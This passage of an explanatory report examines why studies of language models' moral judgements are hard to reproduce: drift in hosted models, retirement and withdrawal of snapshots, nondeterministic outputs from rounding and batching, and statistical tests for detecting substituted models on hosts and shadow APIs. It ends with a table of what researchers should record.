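| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | A later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it | Comments 16% longer; scores of zero for actions rose from 2.1% to 4.6% |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Renamed and missing menu options | Average confidence in action scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Nothing | Scores of zero for actions rose from 1% or less to 8% |

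A model's stated knowledge cutoff is unreliable, but Sonnet's answers changed on the same days as its stated cutoff did. Vasilyev identified the unusual Opus days from the answers themselves, which exaggerates the contrast with other days. A fairer comparison, between all the days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and all the days after, still showed significant differences on 11 of 12 measures across the two Opus settings.

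Even so, 95% of scores across all the apps and days had the same sign as the median score for that action. For every configuration except Mistral, answers given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated most pairs of models on the same day.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews gives the smallest change that the study could detect. This matters for moral verdicts because they often come from small samples. If a model approves of an action in 70 of 100 runs this year and 60 of 100 next year, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the model may not have changed. With 1,000 runs each year, the interval for the same fall would be about 6 to 14 points.

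### Retired and withdrawn models

A study that used a dated model name can be repeated only while the developer keeps that snapshot running. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for chat variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months later.

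The table combines these two lists with the older snapshots in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The dates come from the developers and apply to their own APIs.

| Study | Closed model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues | Claude 2.1 | 21 July 2025 |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| Katz and Zamir | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 |
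| Kirgis and colleagues | gpt-5-chat-latest | 23 July 2026 |
| Wang and colleagues | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 10 August 2026 |
| Huang | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 |
| Posner and Saran | GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| Bessis and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 at the latest |
| Suttle and Lillis | GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 |

Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there. The open-weight models in the same studies, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, don't depend on a developer's shutdown date.

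Retirement also affects models used to prepare a study's material or grade its answers. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to retell disputes and grade free-form advice, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1-mini to sort replies into verdicts. After January 2027, nobody will be able to use those models through OpenAI's standard API to grade new answers the same way, even if the answers come from an open-weight model.

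A model may also still run but no longer accept the original request. Anthropic's API version dated 21 October 2026 no longer has a temperature setting and returns an error if a request includes one. Someone repeating an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 at a chosen temperature would have to use an older API version.

Developers can keep a retired model without letting researchers use it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, still offers the model to paying users of the app and by request through the API. Anthropic doesn't promise to keep its other models available after retirement. OpenAI's retirement policy doesn't mention preserving weights, though it says some developers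 may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Access can also end for reasons unrelated to a developer's plans. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. A notice period and preserved weights would not have helped researchers who were halfway through a study. They lost 19 days and could not assume the service was unchanged when it returned.

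### Identical requests, different answers

Vasilyev cites a 2025 study by Atıl and colleagues in which hosted models gave different outputs for identical requests at temperature 0, even though a model at that setting always picks the token with the highest score. The models' accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

One cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting with 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

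Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token. Hosts also process many users' requests together in batches to use their hardware efficiently. The software may order the additions differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 40, so the rounding errors in one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

These rounding errors usually have no effect on the answer. But if "yes" scores 12.001 and "no" scores 12.000, an error of 0.002 can put "no" ahead. When a model reasons before it answers, one different word early in the reasoning can also change everything that follows, so two runs may reach opposite verdicts through different arguments. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls the random draw, not the rounding. Rounding may be one reason the models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested changed their answers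 to legal questions at temperature 0.

Researchers who run a model themselves can remove most of this variation by sending one request at a time on the same hardware and software. They can also use software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, though it runs more slowly. Users of a hosted model can only repeat each request and report how much the answers vary. This variation is still easier to handle than drift or retirement, because a later study can check whether a model approves at the same rate without reproducing every word.

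### Testing which model a host runs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether a host is running the weights that the developer published. The researcher first runs those weights on a trusted machine to collect a reference sample of replies, then sends the same prompts to the host with the same settings. Next, the researcher takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character. If both samples come from the same model, a reply from one should match a reply from the other about as well as it matches replies from its own sample. The difference is:

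distance = (average match within the reference sample) + (average match within the host's sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples)

Chance alone will produce some distance. To find out how much, the researcher can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If only a small share of the random splits, such as 5%, give a distance as large as the real one, the researcher concludes that the samples differ.

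In a simplified case with one prompt and one-word verdicts, a pair of replies scores 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the reference model says "yes" in 8 of 10 runs and the hosted one in 5 of 10. Two reference replies match 64.4% of the time, two hosted replies 44.4%, and one from each 50%. The distance is 0.644 + 0.444 − 2 × 0.5, or about 0.09. Randomly shuffling the replies between the two groups would give a distance at least that large about 35% of the time, so the test can't distinguish the groups. If the counts were 80 of 100 and 50 of 100, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would give a distance as large as the observed one.

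Longer replies give the test more text to compare. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of 10 replies per passage. The test's median chance of detecting an alteration, such as coarser rounding of the weights or a hidden watermark, was 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It almost always detected a completely different model, but caught a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

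In summer 2024, the team then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one model on one company's service. The companies claimed that each endpoint ran one of four Llama models. The test flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. It flagged 11 of the 31: all four from Perplexity, three of four from Amazon Bedrock, two of four from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together.

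Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the small Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Almeida and colleagues used Llama 2 through Amazon Bedrock, but this audit didn't cover Llama 2, so it can't show whether their results were affected.

A flag shows that the text differs, but the verdicts may still agree. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Researchers who depend on a host should therefore run the test on their own dilemmas. Each of the original audits cost less than a dollar.

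Substitution is also a risk when researchers buy access to closed models from unofficial services, called shadow APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test to compare eight model configurations from three such services with the official API. The replies from one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed from the official models' replies on both mathematics and science questions. A separate method that identifies models from their answers also found discrepancies. The paper warns that a service could pass the test while running the wrong model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

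Nobody outside the company has reference weights for a closed model, but the test can compare the model's replies from two dates. If the original study published the model's raw replies, a later researcher can use them as the reference sample and test for drift before interpreting a new result.

### What open weights preserve

Downloaded weights don't change, but a family name such as "Qwen" doesn't identify which weights a study used. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks related to trust. Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than chance would explain. Developers can also replace files in an online repository, so a study needs to give the exact revision it used.

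Even with the same weights, a script run again next year may send a slightly different prompt, because the chat template that can add a default system message may also insert the current date. Publishing the final text, including everything the template added, lets others send the same prompt.

Numerical precision and software can also affect a model's answers. Gao and colleagues' test could usually detect 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model, so researchers can't assume that a compressed copy gives the same answers as the original. Two programs running the same model may also use different defaults for settings the researcher left blank, or add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. If an open-weight study reports only "Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0", readers have to guess the precision, the software and the other settings.

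Some models are impractical to run even when their weights are available. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most researchers would use a host for a model that size, which brings back the problem of altered weights.

### Whether researchers should use closed models

The argument against using closed models in academic work is that other researchers need to be able to check the results. A company with the only copy of a model can change or withdraw it, and may do so because of a critical study. Anthropic itself says that one downside of retiring models is that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. On this view, academics should use open-weight models unless they can explain why their question requires a closed one.

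Avoiding closed models would leave the most widely used systems unstudied. Kirgis and colleagues argue that researchers should test models in conditions as close as possible to real use. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and an experiment with Llama on a university server can't show what ChatGPT tells them. Historians and political scientists also study events that nobody can rerun, so they rely on good records. Cen and colleagues collected answers during the 2024 campaign because nobody could have recovered them later, and published the dataset for others to analyse.

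Vasilyev found that most judgements kept the same direction for a month, despite changes to three of the services. Kirgis and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed system can change the next day. An old result can still be useful, though only a new test will show how far it still holds.

Whether a study should use a closed model depends on its purpose, as does the choice between testing an app and testing the model behind it. The objection to closed models is strongest when a study uses one only for convenience, for example to rewrite stories or grade replies when an open-weight model could have done the same task.

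Researchers who study a closed model can also run an open-weight model under the same protocol. If a later team reproduces the open model's result but not the closed model's, a difference in procedure is less likely to be the cause. ChatGPT-4o's steady results served as this kind of check in the comparison of August and October 2025, but OpenAI has since retired the API version of that model too.

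### A record for later researchers

Reporting checklists cover part of what a later researcher needs to repeat a study. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models, includes the model's version, the prompts and the settings. The audits of hosts and apps show why a study should also record the route used to reach the model, the dates and the raw replies. If a provider doesn't disclose a detail, the researcher should write "unknown" rather than leave it out.

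| What to record | Hosted model or app | Model on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact name requested, any name returned, and the host or app | Repository, revision and a checksum of the weight files |
| Dates | Time of every request | Date of the run |
| Text sent | Every system prompt and question, in order | The final text after the chat template |
| Settings | API version, temperature, reasoning effort, tools, memory and account tier, including defaults | Temperature, random seed, reasoning setting and length limit |
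| Computation | Precision and server details, if disclosed | Precision, software versions, hardware and batch size |
| Repetition | Runs per question and test-retest agreement | Runs per question and test-retest agreement |
| Output | Raw replies, refusals and errors | Raw replies, refusals and errors |
| Scoring | Code, rules for missing answers, and the identity of any grading model | Code, rules for missing answers, and the identity of any grading model |
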